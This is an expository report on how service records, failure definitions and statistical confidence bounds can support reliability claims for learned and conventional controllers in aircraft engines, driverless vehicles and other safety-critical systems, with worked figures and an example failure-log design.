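# Field reliability evidence for learned controllers in safety-critical systems

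## Controllers, failures and what a service record can show

Field reliability evidence is a record of how machines fail in service and how much they operated over the same period. Regulators, manufacturers and accident investigators use it to judge whether a control system is dependable enough for work in which a failure can kill people. Most of this evidence concerns controls whose behaviour engineers fixed in advance, in mechanisms or program code. Learned controllers get their behaviour from training on data, and it is not obvious how much of the older evidence, or the older methods for interpreting it, applies to them.

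Aircraft engine controls are a good starting case because engineers have built mechanical, electronic and manual versions, and investigators have published detailed accounts of their failures. Among learned controllers, driverless taxis have the largest published operating record.

### One engine, three kinds of control

A controller senses the state of a machine, decides what to do about it and acts. In a turbine engine, it acts mainly by setting the amount of fuel. *Aircraft Turbine Engine Control Research at NASA Glenn Research Center* (Garg, 2013) describes the job as working out how much fuel will give the power the pilot has requested, metering that amount into the combustion chamber, and holding the power steady when the airflow or flight conditions change. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handbook for mechanics, too much fuel for the available air can overheat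 the turbine blades or stall the compressor, while too little puts the flame out. A typical engine has six or seven sensors for shaft speeds, pressures and temperatures. No sensor can measure thrust in flight, so the controller regulates a shaft speed or a pressure ratio as a stand-in.

A mechanical control sets fuel flow without a computer. The usual type in engines is hydromechanical, in which fluid pressure and moving parts do the calculating. The engine drives the unit through gears, so the unit's speed follows the engine's. Engine pressures and temperatures move other parts inside the unit, and cams and servo valves convert the combined movement into a fuel flow. The FAA rates this type as less accurate than an electronic control, which can take in more measurements.

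In a single-channel electronic control, one computer replaces the calculating parts. *Limited Power*, a Transportation Safety Board of Canada report on a hard landing in British Columbia, describes such a control on the Arriel 2B helicopter engine. The computer drives a stepper motor, an electric motor that turns in small fixed increments, to adjust the fuel valve. There is no second identical computer to take over. When the computer detects a sufficiently serious fault, it freezes the stepper motor, and the engine keeps burning fuel at the same rate. Modern airliner engines typically have two channels, each able to run the engine alone.

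Under manual control, a person sets the fuel flow directly. This is the backup on the Arriel 2B. After a freeze, the pilot has to release a lock on the throttle and then use the twist grip to do the governing that the computer did before.

Pooling failure records by the names of these systems would mix different machines, because the same name can cover different designs. Garg takes "full authority digital engine control" (FADEC) to mean that no manual override is possible, and the FAA's handbook reserves the term for systems without a hydromechanical backup. Yet *MD Helicopters 600N, ZK-ILD, Engine control malfunction and forced landing* (2021), an accident report by New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission, describes a FADEC with a manual mode on the MD 600N helicopter. The meaning of "manual mode" also varies. In the handbook's example, selecting it gives control of the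 fuel to a hydromechanical governor, while on the MD 600N the pilot's twist grip moves the metering valve. The MD 600N's computer also has a second, simpler governing channel, so it is not strictly single-channel, although both channels drive the same stepper motor.

### When the decision is learned

In a conventional electronic control, an engineer can give the reason for every rule. Garg describes the usual logic for a large turbofan. The computer compares the measured fan speed with the speed set by the pilot's lever and calculates a fuel flow that would close the gap. It takes the lower of that flow and an acceleration limit, which mainly prevents compressor stall. It then takes the higher of the result and a deceleration limit, which keeps the flame from going out. A reviewer can trace either limit to the requirement behind it.

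Suppose engineers instead train a neural network on engine runs until it converts the same six or seven readings into a fuel flow. The sensors and the valve stay the same, but thousands of numerical weights replace the rules. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* identifies this as the break with earlier practice. Designers normally derive each low-level requirement from a higher one and justify the step, but nobody can do that for a network's weights. The agency expects its general rules, which require a system to perform its intended function and its designers to mitigate failures, to remain adequate for such systems. It does not expect the same of its detailed software guidance.

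The roadmap also separates "learned" from "learning" systems. A learned system finishes its training before release and stays fixed in service. Its developer may collect operating data and train a new version, but each version goes through safety assurance before use. A learning system keeps changing while it operates, so nobody can approve each version, and any assurance has to cover the learning process itself, which the FAA treats as a research topic. A thousand service hours on a fixed model all apply to the same controller, while a learning system's hours are spread over a series of controllers, of which only the last is still in use.

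Designers can also confine the learning to one part of the system. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) refers to machine learning for both perception and decision tasks, and the engine can illustrate each. No sensor directly measures the temperature at the turbine inlet, so a trained model might estimate it, which would be a perception task. Hand-written limits would still set the fuel flow and would contain the effects of some bad estimates, but an estimate that is too low would let too much fuel through. In a fully learned controller, the trained model sets the fuel flow itself. From here on, "learned controller" means any control system in which trained models determine some or all of the actions.

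A perception component can produce a wrong output without causing the machine to fail. Burton gives the example of a pedestrian detector, whose designers have to specify at what distance it must detect people, how much of a person may be hidden from view, and how many misses in a row the rest of the system can tolerate before it does something unsafe. Converting a count of missed detections into a count of control failures therefore requires knowledge of everything downstream of the detector.

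### What counts as a failure, and over how much use

The FAA's *Guidance Material For 14 CFR § 33.28, Engine Control Systems* (2014) defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component or system can no longer function as intended. This includes both loss of function and malfunction. An error is a person's mistake in the requirements, design or implementation, which may lead to a failure.

Counting failures requires a threshold for what counts as one. Under the same guidance, power control is lost when an engine control failure leaves the engine unable to reach 85% of its rated power or prevents anyone from varying the power normally. For thrust from turbine engines, the threshold is 90%. An engine that could still reach 88% would count as a failure by the thrust threshold but not by the power threshold. Setting a threshold is harder for learned controllers because their developers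 often cannot say what the right output is for every input. Burton addresses this by defining safe behaviour as a set of bounds on the outputs, with some tolerance for individual errors. The failure count then depends on where the developers set the bounds.

A failure mode is the way in which a system fails. An engine control can lose its output, so that the engine runs down. Its output can also stick, as on the Arriel 2B, or be wrong but plausible, which is often the hardest failure to catch. AIN's trade-press report *NTSB targets Rolls-Royce helicopter engine FADEC* (2008) describes a probable case of the last kind. A Bell 407 helicopter lost engine power in a low hover and crashed fatally. US investigators later found that, with the control in automatic mode, the engine ran erratically and sometimes lost power as the throttle advanced. They suspected erratic signals from a potentiometer,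 a variable resistor of the kind used to convert a lever's position into a voltage. A hard fault in that part would not have set off a warning.

A trained model can fail without the warning light that a frozen valve triggers. It will usually output a fuel flow for any set of readings, and a bad value looks much like a good one. Developers can add checks on the output or have the model attach a confidence score, but a score helps only if it is calibrated. For example, about 80% of detections scored at 0.8 should be correct.

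A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, which is the amount of operation observed. If a fleet flies 200,000 hours and its controls fail four times, the rate is two per 100,000 hours. If those hours consisted of 400,000 short flights, the rate is also one per 100,000 flights. Both figures are correct, and which is more useful depends on what wears the system out or triggers its faults. For a backup, the natural unit of exposure is one use. If pilots have needed a helicopter's manual mode twice in 10,000 flight hours, its exposure is two uses.

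Exposure measures how much a system operated, but not its operating profile, which is the mix of situations it meets and how often it meets each. A hypothetical control might fail once in every million abrupt demands for power and never otherwise. A helicopter lifting loads on a long line might make 40 such demands an hour, and one ferrying passengers might make two. With identical controls, the first would have four failures per 100,000 hours and the second 0.2. Burton points out that a learned system's measured failure rate also depends on how often the triggering situations occur, and that nobody knows that distribution exactly for something as complex as automated driving.

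### Random and systematic failure

Engineers divide failures by cause into random and systematic. A random failure is physical and occurs in one unit, such as when a wire corrodes through or a part breaks. Its timing can be described only by a probability. A systematic failure comes from a flaw in the design, the software or the training. Every copy has the flaw, and the failure recurs whenever its trigger does.

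The Arriel 2B engine has had possible examples of both a fault confined to one helicopter and a weakness in the design. When investigators took apart the fuel unit from the Canadian hard landing, they found a sliver of rubber seal that could have obstructed the metering valve. It did not match any seal fitted in the unit, so it had probably got in during manufacture or maintenance. In 2002 the helicopter's maker, Eurocopter, had written to operators about a separate problem, a mismatch between the stepper motor's expected and actual positions. It asked them to shut the engine down completely before refuelling, because each shutdown reset the computer. The engine's maker, Turbomeca, addressed this design weakness with software that tolerated more mismatch and, in 2004, a modified fuel unit with a longer rack for the motor. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada concluded that the design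 problem had not contributed to the hard landing.

Either cause can leave the fuel valve stuck in place, so a record that lists only "fuel flow fixed" cannot show which one was responsible. The two causes need different responses. Replacing a contaminated unit solves the problem for that helicopter, but a stepper motor problem remains if the replacement has the same design.

Software has only systematic failures. It does not corrode or wear, and whatever faults it has are there from the first day. Some engineers have concluded that a failure rate for software makes no sense, since a program is either correct or it is not. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, grant the premise and then show where the rate comes from. The program is fixed, but the world feeds it an irregular sequence of inputs, and now and then one of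 them hits a fault. Let p be the chance that any one input does so, and K the number of inputs the program handles per hour. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is then

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very close to 1 − e^(−Kpt) when p is small.

Reliability engineers use the second expression for a component that fails at a constant rate, which here is Kp. A control program that runs ten times a second handles 36,000 inputs an hour. If one input in ten billion triggers a fault, the program will fail about once in 280,000 hours, even though the program itself does not change.

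The derivation assumes that p stays constant and that inputs are independent. But engine readings a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a program that fails on one will probably fail on the next several, and it is sensible to count the burst as one event. More importantly, p is the share of inputs that trigger a fault, so it depends on the operating profile as well as the program. The same code has different failure rates in long-line work and on ferry flights.

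*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* also concludes that probabilistic measures suit systematic failures as well as random ones. Some of the literature is still sceptical. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from features of the development process, such as code structure or the rate at which testers found defects, because the available methods did not produce results anyone could be confident in. That is a good reason to distrust forecasts made before release, but a much weaker reason to distrust counts of failures in service, where the difficulty is getting enough operating hours to support a claim of very high reliability.

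This account largely fits a frozen learned controller. Burton describes how certain inputs expose weaknesses in the trained model, caused for example by gaps in the training data. The computer running the model can also break, which conventional safety standards already cover. The step that followed Eurocopter's letter, in which engineers identified a mechanism and changed the part responsible, is missing. The FAA warns that a learned system's abnormal behaviour may not be identifiable in advance, which undermines the usual practice of listing each failure mode and its effects before release. Failures in service then become one of the main ways of discovering failure modes.

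### Three uses of a service record

The simplest use of a service record is to estimate how often a particular system fails. This requires a definition of failure, a complete count of failures and a trustworthy figure for exposure. The estimate holds for the operating profile the record covers.

People also use service records to argue that one system fails less often than another. For that comparison, both records need to use the same definition of failure and the same unit of exposure, and cover similar work. An analyst also has to decide which system each failure belongs to. In the New Zealand accident, in June 2018, the MD 600N's computer detected faults and held the fuel flow constant, as its designers intended. The pilot did not switch to manual mode, the rotor speed went out of limits, and one person died in the forced landing. The Commission thought the pilot had likely misunderstood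 manual mode, which was never demonstrated in flight during training. An analyst could attribute that accident to the electronic control, the manual backup or the combination, and each choice would give a different result when comparing electronic with manual control.

The most ambitious use of a service record is as evidence about a different system, such as a successor or a learned replacement. Recording more hours adds little support for this use. The two systems must share causes of failure, which may be true for some parts and not for others. A learned controller fitted to an Arriel 2B engine would still need the wiring, the stepper motor and the fuel valve, so past failures of those parts would remain informative. The engine's record includes no failures of a trained model, because none was controlling the fuel.

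## Setting a target and working out how much operation it takes

A fleet that has flown 50,000 hours without losing engine control has an observed failure rate of zero, but its true rate may be higher, so the record supports only an upper limit. Safety targets are usually upper limits too, such as no more than one loss of power control per 100,000 hours. To check a record against a target, an analyst also has to choose a confidence level, which sets the acceptable risk of being misled by luck.

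### From a rate to a number of hours

If a controller fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). At one failure per 100,000 hours, a fleet has a 37% chance of getting through 100,000 hours with no failures, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that the true rate is lower. The chance of getting through 300,000 hours with no failures is only 5%, so a clean record that long is stronger evidence of a lower rate.

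To generalise this, choose a confidence level C and find the rate at which a clean record would have had a probability of only 1 − C:

e^(−λT) = 1 − C, which gives λ = −ln(1 − C)/T.

After T hours without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is −ln(0.05)/T, or about 3/T. At 99% confidence, it is 4.61/T. NIST's *Trend tests*, part of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, uses the average time between failures, which is the reciprocal of the rate. In its example, a system that has run for 800 hours without failing has an average of at least 267 hours between failures, at 95% confidence. If the failure rate is constant, hours from several machines can be added together, so ten machines running for 100 hours each count the same as one running for 1,000.

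The 95% means that a system no better than the target would produce a failure-free record this long at most 5% of the time. It is not strictly the probability that the system meets its target. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the system satisfies the condition, but that reading requires a further assumption about how likely each failure rate was before anyone collected data. If every rate was equally likely, both readings give the same bound.

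### Records with failures, and systems used on occasion

When a fleet has had k failures in T hours, the bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have had a probability of 1 − C. Finding it directly means solving an equation with k + 1 terms, but the answer is also a percentile of the chi-square distribution, which any statistics package provides:

upper bound = χ²(C; 2k + 2) / 2T

Here χ²(C; 2k + 2) is the value that a chi-square variable with 2k + 2 degrees of freedom stays below with probability C. Half of that value replaces the 3.00 used for zero failures. At 95% confidence, NIST lists this half-value as 4.74 for one failure, 6.30 for two and 16.96 for ten.

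A test that allows no failures is the shortest, but many good systems fail it. A controller that fails at half the target rate has only a 22% chance of passing. A test that allows ten failures takes almost six times as long, and the same controller passes about three times in four. Testers have to decide how many failures to allow before they start. Suppose an operator plans a zero-failure test, sees one failure, and extends the test to the length of one that allows a single failure. A system exactly at the target rate would then pass 7.6% of the time, not 5%.

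For a system that works only on occasion, such as a backup, the calculation uses the probability p of failing on each use. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, so the number of uses required is

n = ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p), or very nearly −ln(1 − C)/p when p is small.

Showing with 95% confidence that a backup fails no more than once in 1,000 uses takes 2,995 uses without a failure. If the backup is a helicopter's manual mode and pilots need it twice in 10,000 flight hours, a fleet would have to fly about 15 million hours to collect that many uses, while deliberate trials would be much quicker.

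### Three targets compared

The table shows how much operation each of three targets requires at 95% confidence. The first two are about the size of targets that regulators have used for aircraft engine controls. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* cites the third as the requirement for airliner flight controls.

| Target | Hours with no failures | Hours with one failure | Hours with two failures |
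|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 474,000 | 630,000 |
| 15 per million hours | 200,000 | 316,000 | 420,000 |
| 1 per billion hours | 3.0 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion |

One failure increases the hours required in every row by 58%. If the fleet stops at the zero-failure figure despite a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises by 58% instead. With one failure, the bound is 1.6 per 100,000 hours after 300,000 hours of operation, 24 per million after 200,000 hours, and 1.6 per billion after three billion hours.

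A fleet of 4,000 driverless vehicles, each running ten hours a day, accumulates 40,000 hours a day. It would reach 300,000 hours in just over a week, but three billion hours would take 205 years, or 325 years if one failure occurred. The calculation also works in miles, the usual unit for crash rates.

If a target is worded vaguely, the amount of operation needed to demonstrate it can vary tenfold. IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems, expresses its targets as bands, and the strictest band for continuously operating systems runs from one to ten dangerous failures per billion hours. For that band, Ladkin and Littlewood give 300 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence, which is enough to demonstrate a rate no higher than ten per billion hours. The standard's own annex, reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, gives three billion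 hours, enough to demonstrate a rate no higher than one.

### Why the strictest targets are out of reach

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, made the best-known version of this argument in 1993. Their example allows a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, or about one failure per ten billion hours, which is stricter than one per billion hours. They calculate the average test time before a system that only just meets this target first fails.

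| Systems on test | Expected time to first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They think testers could rarely afford to test more than ten systems at once. A test that stops at the first failure also distinguishes poorly between good and bad systems. If testers set it up to reject a good system only 5% of the time, it has a more than 50% chance of accepting one that is ten times worse than the target. Waiting for three failures reduces that chance to about 1%, but the test then takes 342 years even with 10,000 systems.

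Developers usually test a program, fix whatever made it fail and test it again, and the failures get rarer. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extrapolates to the current version, so the estimate uses data from the whole history of debugging. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed, and on fewer than one in 1,000 after its sixth. At ten inputs a second, their target corresponds to a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the programmers would reach it by removing 23 bugs.

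The 23rd bug would be very hard to find. According to the fitted curve, it would cause a failure about once in 100 trillion inputs, so at ten inputs a second it would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs in the experiment, the expected wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Butler and Finelli also tried a much easier case, with one input a minute, a test running 1,000 times faster than real time and a target of one failure per billion hours. The expected wait was still 19 to 66 years. With a growth model, developers can skip the long test of the final version, but they still have to find bugs almost as rare as the failures the target allows.

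Real debugging records also show diminishing returns from testing. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* follows a command-and-control system through 130 failures. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. The paper also cites IBM data in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running, so removing one makes almost no difference to the failure rate.

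The paper's more serious objection, which applies at any level of reliability, is that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how bad it might be. The cautious response is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the hours since the last fix. This is at least as justified for a learned controller, because retraining can change thousands of weights at once, leaving developers less reason to assume that everything that worked before still works.

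Engineers use redundancy to build very reliable hardware from less reliable parts, and Butler and Finelli considered whether it could do the same for software. Three teams would write three versions of a program, and the machine would act on the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But engineers would have to show that the failures are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and a given pair fails together once in ten million hours. That is 1,000 times more often than independence would imply, yet a 100-year test would probably contain no joint failures. In the best-known experiment, by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and far more of their failures coincided than independence would predict.

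Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached much the same conclusion from a broader survey of the evidence in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered reliability growth models, testing of a fixed version, redundancy and good engineering practice, and argued that each becomes insufficient as targets get stricter. Combining them supports stronger claims, but these still fall several orders of magnitude short of what some real applications require.

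They show that after a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, an observer with no other information can give it only an even chance of surviving another t₀ hours. More generally, if the observer starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the chance of surviving a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). For a ten-hour flight to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, t₀ has to be about ten billion hours, which matches Butler and Finelli's figure.

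### What is within reach

None of this rules out more modest targets. Butler and Finelli's argument is about "ultrareliability", their term for rates below one failure in ten million hours. The engine-control targets in the table above allow failure rates at least 100 times higher than that. A fleet of 100 helicopters flying 500 hours a year each would accumulate 300,000 hours in six years.

The computerised protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had a moderate reliability target. It shuts the reactor down when necessary, so its target was a probability of failure per demand. The designers originally wanted one in 10,000. Before licensing, engineers tested the software heavily, but the tests did not represent the demands it would meet in service. Experts combined the results with an analysis of the code and other evidence, and agreed that together these supported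 only one in 1,000. A review of the whole plant's safety found that sufficient. Demonstrating one in 10,000 at 99% confidence requires about 46,000 failure-free demands, and engineers ran a representative statistical test on that scale after licensing.

Cheap computing has made tests of this kind much easier. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes an automated system at a British defence laboratory that ran 320 test cases per second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine would run 4.61 million tests in under eight minutes, enough to claim a failure probability of one in a million at 99% confidence if every test succeeded. In a day, the same machine could try every possible input to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags. Ashmore accepts that this does not apply to software whose failures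 must be counted per hour, where the requirement becomes 4.61 million hours.

He also explains why even a rough figure is useful. Suppose software and a mechanical part back each other up, and a separate component can also cause the system to fail. The mechanical part has a failure rate of 10⁻² and the separate component 10⁻⁵. Analysts sometimes assign software an absurdly low rate, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes the separate component look like the main risk. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, the backed-up pair contributes about 10⁻⁴, ten times as much as the separate component, and improvements should start with the pair.

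Simulation raises the level of reliability that testing can demonstrate, but there is still a limit. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier paper and said they had never proposed a fixed numerical ceiling, although others often credited them with one. They thought that faster computers had made far longer simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubts were now whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. The second doubt is large for a learned controller, because its developers often cannot say what the correct output is.

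Earlier evidence can also shorten a test. NIST describes a Bayesian method in which analysts add past failures and hours to the new ones, provided they come from the same system or one believed to be equally reliable. Analysts can use similar methods to carry evidence over to a new software version. Suppose a control failed once in 200,000 hours in an earlier trial, and the target is at most one failure per 100,000 hours at 95% confidence. By the Bayesian method, another 100,000 hours without a failure would be enough. With the chi-square formula, one failure in the combined 300,000 hours gives an upper limit of 1.6 failures per 100,000 hours, which misses the target. The results differ because the two methods start from different assumptions about the failure rate before any data came in, and those assumptions affect the answer when there are so few failures.

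The method can also count opinion as earlier evidence, and it gives opinion a lot of weight. If engineers think it as likely as not that a control averages more than 200,000 hours between failures, NIST's "weak" version of the method counts that judgement as about 139,000 failure-free hours. The test for one failure per 100,000 hours then falls from 300,000 hours to 161,000. That may be reasonable if the judgement rests on long experience with near-identical controls, but it would be hard to justify for the first learned controller of its kind. For a target of one failure per billion hours, a fleet that had run for a million hours would need earlier evidence worth another 2,999 million, so nearly all the confidence would come from the engineers' prior beliefs.

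A system's design can make a strict reliability claim easier to support. Sizewell B's main protection system had 100,000 lines of code, with a much simpler hard-wired system behind it. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* suggests testing the complex system statistically and trying to prove the simple one correct. If the main system fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that the backup is flawed at all, the chance that both fail on a given demand is no more than one in a million. This assumes that a flaw in the backup is unrelated to failures of the main system, which is easier to believe than that two programs fail independently. A learned controller could take the main role in such a design, since the main system needs a measured failure rate but no proof of correctness.

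Supporters of current aviation practice reply that it works. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, in nearly 30 years no airliner in passenger service had been lost because software developed to the industry's DO-178B standard or its successor failed to implement its requirements. That record is impressive, but it excludes accidents in which the requirements themselves were wrong, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It also took a very large fleet to produce. The paper counts 27,012 commercial jets in service. If each flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would need about 37 years to reach three billion hours, and those hours would be spread over many different control systems. The record is good evidence that the industry's methods produce safe software in general, but it cannot show that a particular new controller fails less than once in a billion hours.

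### What the formulas assume

Every figure so far assumes that the failure rate is constant, the system does not change, past operation represents future operation, and somebody notices every failure. The formula for systems used occasionally makes the same assumptions, except that it assumes a constant chance of failure per use instead of a constant failure rate. The Bayesian method adds an assumption about the earlier evidence.

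STAT T&E COE (2013), a US military centre for test statistics, points out that assuming a constant failure rate excludes early failures, wear-out and reliability growth. Mechanical parts often violate this assumption because they wear out. A program's failure rate can also change over time, even if the program itself doesn't. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will complete 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. Another program might work for 65,535 runs and then fail because a counter overflows. Daniels and Tudor conclude that the standard model is fundamentally flawed for most software.

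Ladkin (2022) replies in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that these examples violate the model's stated conditions, so they do not count against the model. Littlewood and Strigini also dispute the paper in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*. Ladkin is right about the mathematics, but Daniels and Tudor have identified a practical problem, because an analyst cannot tell from 35,040 failure-free hours that the conditions do not hold. The leap-year fault also shows a limit of pooling hours across a fleet. The 4,000 vehicles that together reach 300,000 hours in just over a week do so in one season's weather and without encountering a 29 February.

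Many programs also retain information from earlier inputs, so the same input does not always produce the same output. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore treat everything the program receives between one reset and the next as a single long input. That works well for a protection system that resets after every use, but for a system that runs for hours, almost every such input is unique. They describe a client who has 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to use it for a critical task, and they argue that the figure is valid only if exactly the same inputs occur again. That condition seems too strict, because the mathematics requires only that future inputs come from the same distribution as past ones, and new inputs can do that. But it is very difficult to show that two distributions match when hardly any input has occurred twice, as is the case for every trip a driverless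 car makes.

Small differences between past and future use can matter a great deal. Ladkin and Littlewood mention software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. If that combination never occurred in the old application but occasionally occurs in the new one, the software will fail there, no matter how long it ran without failure before. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

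The hypothetical helicopter control from the previous section shows how large the error can be. It has a 55% chance of completing 300,000 hours of ferry flights without a failure, which would meet a target of one failure per 100,000 hours. In long-line work, it fails at four times that rate.

If operators record only half of all failures, T hours with no recorded failures support an upper bound on the failure rate of 6/T instead of 3/T, and demonstrating the target of one failure per 100,000 hours takes 600,000 hours. This correction requires a separate estimate of the share of failures that go unrecorded, because that share can't be worked out from the failure count.

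## Recording failures, near misses and hours of operation

In 2010 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating whether electronic throttles were making Toyota cars accelerate on their own. It had 426,911 complaints from drivers of all makes of car and about 429,000 warranty claims on Toyota's throttle systems. NHTSA could not calculate a failure rate from either set of records, because nobody knew what share of failures each one included. Analysts can avoid much of this problem by designing the record before a fleet enters service.

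### Decisions to make before counting

The analyst first draws a boundary around the control system, which includes the sensors, wiring, computer, actuators, any backup, and the operator if the design relies on a person to take over. Toyota's electronic throttle consisted of position sensors on the pedal, wiring, the engine computer, and a motor and more sensors at the throttle valve, which limits the air entering the engine. A floor mat that traps the pedal is outside that boundary, although it can feel much like an electronic fault to the driver. The analyst should keep such events in the record and mark them as outside the boundary, because another analyst may need to draw it elsewhere.

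Analysts also have to define a failure before they read the event reports. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) defines unintended acceleration as any acceleration that the driver did not purposely cause, which includes fluctuating idle speeds and hesitant, lurching responses to the pedal. An older term, "sudden acceleration", covers only high-power acceleration from a standstill or very low speed with an apparent loss of braking. Of 304 complaints about 2007–2010 Camrys, 23% concerned drivability problems at road speed, and none of those involved a crash. An analyst who chooses a definition after reading the complaints can change the result by including or excluding that group.

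Near misses need their own definition, such as an event in which the controller's output strayed from the intended value by a stated margin but a person, a backup or luck prevented a failure. Near misses usually outnumber failures, so they give earlier warning, but counting them as failures would inflate the failure rate.

The log should record calendar time as well as running hours and uses, because corrosion continues while a machine is parked. Logging all three takes little effort, and it is often impossible to reconstruct one from another later.

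ISO 14224, an international standard for the oil and gas industry, sets boundaries for classes of equipment and records failure mode, cause and method of detection in separate fields, so that companies can pool their records. IEC 60300-3-2 is a general guide to collecting reliability and maintenance data from equipment in service. Both standards were written for conventional equipment, so records for a learned controller need additional fields.

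### Logging every unit

The log should include every unit from the day it enters service, even those that never fail. If 100 controllers each run for 1,000 hours and four fail, the rate is four failures per 100,000 hours. An analyst who has only the hours recorded on repair forms would count four failures in at most 4,000 hours and calculate a rate at least 25 times too high.

The log must also record when observation of each unit began and ended, and why it ended. Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016), in *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems*, a Thales Avionics study for the FAA, distinguish records that stop at a fixed time from records that stop at a failure. The chi-square formula in the previous section, with 2k + 2 degrees of freedom, applies when observation stops at a fixed time. If it stops at the k-th failure, the formula should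 use 2k degrees of freedom. For two failures at 95% confidence, the multiplier is then 4.74 instead of 6.30, so using the wrong formula makes the bound either a quarter too low or a third too high.

Repairs complicate the count of operating hours because they don't all restore a unit to the same condition. Mutuel and colleagues distinguish maintenance that leaves a unit as good as new from maintenance that leaves it in the state it was in just before failure. A replacement fuel pump starts at zero hours, but an old pump with a new seal still has most of its earlier wear. Each repair entry therefore needs to include the part fitted, the work done and the hours at the time. They warn that ordinary data collection may not capture the detail needed to judge a service record, which is a reason to design the maintenance and problem-reporting systems to record it.

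*Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002) starts from the aviation standard's definition of a software service history, which is a continuous period of operation in a known environment with successive failures recorded. Requiring a continuous period stops an applicant from leaving out periods with many failures. The handbook treats control of software versions as part of problem reporting, since a failure report is of little use if nobody knows which version was running.

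Operators should record operating conditions in the fleet log as well as in the failure reports. For example, a fleet might have eight failures in 100,000 flight hours, six of them in wet snow. Calculating the failure rate in wet snow requires knowing how many hours the fleet flew in it. If it flew 2,000 hours in wet snow, the rate there was 300 failures per 100,000 hours, compared with about two in all other conditions.

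### What goes into an event record

A throttle that stays open after the driver releases the pedal is one failure mode. The cause might be a floor mat, a sticking pedal or a pair of sensor faults. The car's computer might detect the failure, or only the driver might, and the consequence might be a fright or a fatal crash. If a clerk enters "floor mat" as the failure mode, a later search for stuck throttles will miss the event. NASA's failure analysis for the Toyota inquiry has separate columns for the mode, the evidence it would leave, the effect on the throttle and the brakes, and the system's response. The National Academies' *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* includes a shortened version of the analysis.

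Categories chosen by the person who reports an event are often unreliable. NHTSA's complaint form had no code for unintended acceleration, so drivers had to choose the component they thought responsible. NHTSA staff therefore searched the complaint text for keywords and read all 19,269 matches. To check this method, they also searched Camry complaints by component code and found 381 more, of which 146 concerned unintended acceleration. The keyword search had found about 960 Camry complaints, so it had missed roughly one in eight. The missed complaints described much the same mix of incidents as the ones it had found.

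The table is an example record for a hypothetical helicopter in which a learned controller sets the fuel flow. The last five fields are additions for the trained model.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Serial numbers of the machine and the parts inside the boundary | Helicopter 17, fuel unit 0412 |
| Exposure | Hours, uses and calendar age, since new and since the last repair | 1,840 hours; 212 since a new fuel unit |
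| Failure mode | What the output did | Fuel flow too low but plausible for 4 seconds |
| Detection | Who or what noticed, and how soon | Pilot, after 3 seconds; no warning light |
| Consequence | Effect on the machine and on people | Power fell to 88%; near miss under an 85% threshold |
| Cause | Suspected cause, then confirmed cause and the evidence for it | Suspected: slow temperature sensor; examination pending |
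| Corrective action | The change, its date and the units that received it | None yet |
| Model version | Exact version of the trained model and surrounding software | Model 3.1, software 7.4 |
| Inputs before the event | Sensor readings as the model received them, plus its internal state | 60 seconds, ten readings a second |
| Operating conditions | Weather, load, manoeuvre and location | Wet snow, −4°C, lifting on a long line |
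| Intervention | What a person on board or at a remote station did, and when | Pilot selected manual mode after 4 seconds |
| Monitor output | Confidence scores, limit checks and alarms | Confidence 0.93; no limit exceeded |

If the model version and inputs are recorded, engineers can run the same model on the same readings. If the bad fuel flow reappears, the fault is in the model or in the readings it received. If it doesn't, they have reason to suspect the computer or something missing from the recording. Intervention needs its own field because when a pilot takes over after four seconds, engineers can't observe what the controller would have done in the fifth.

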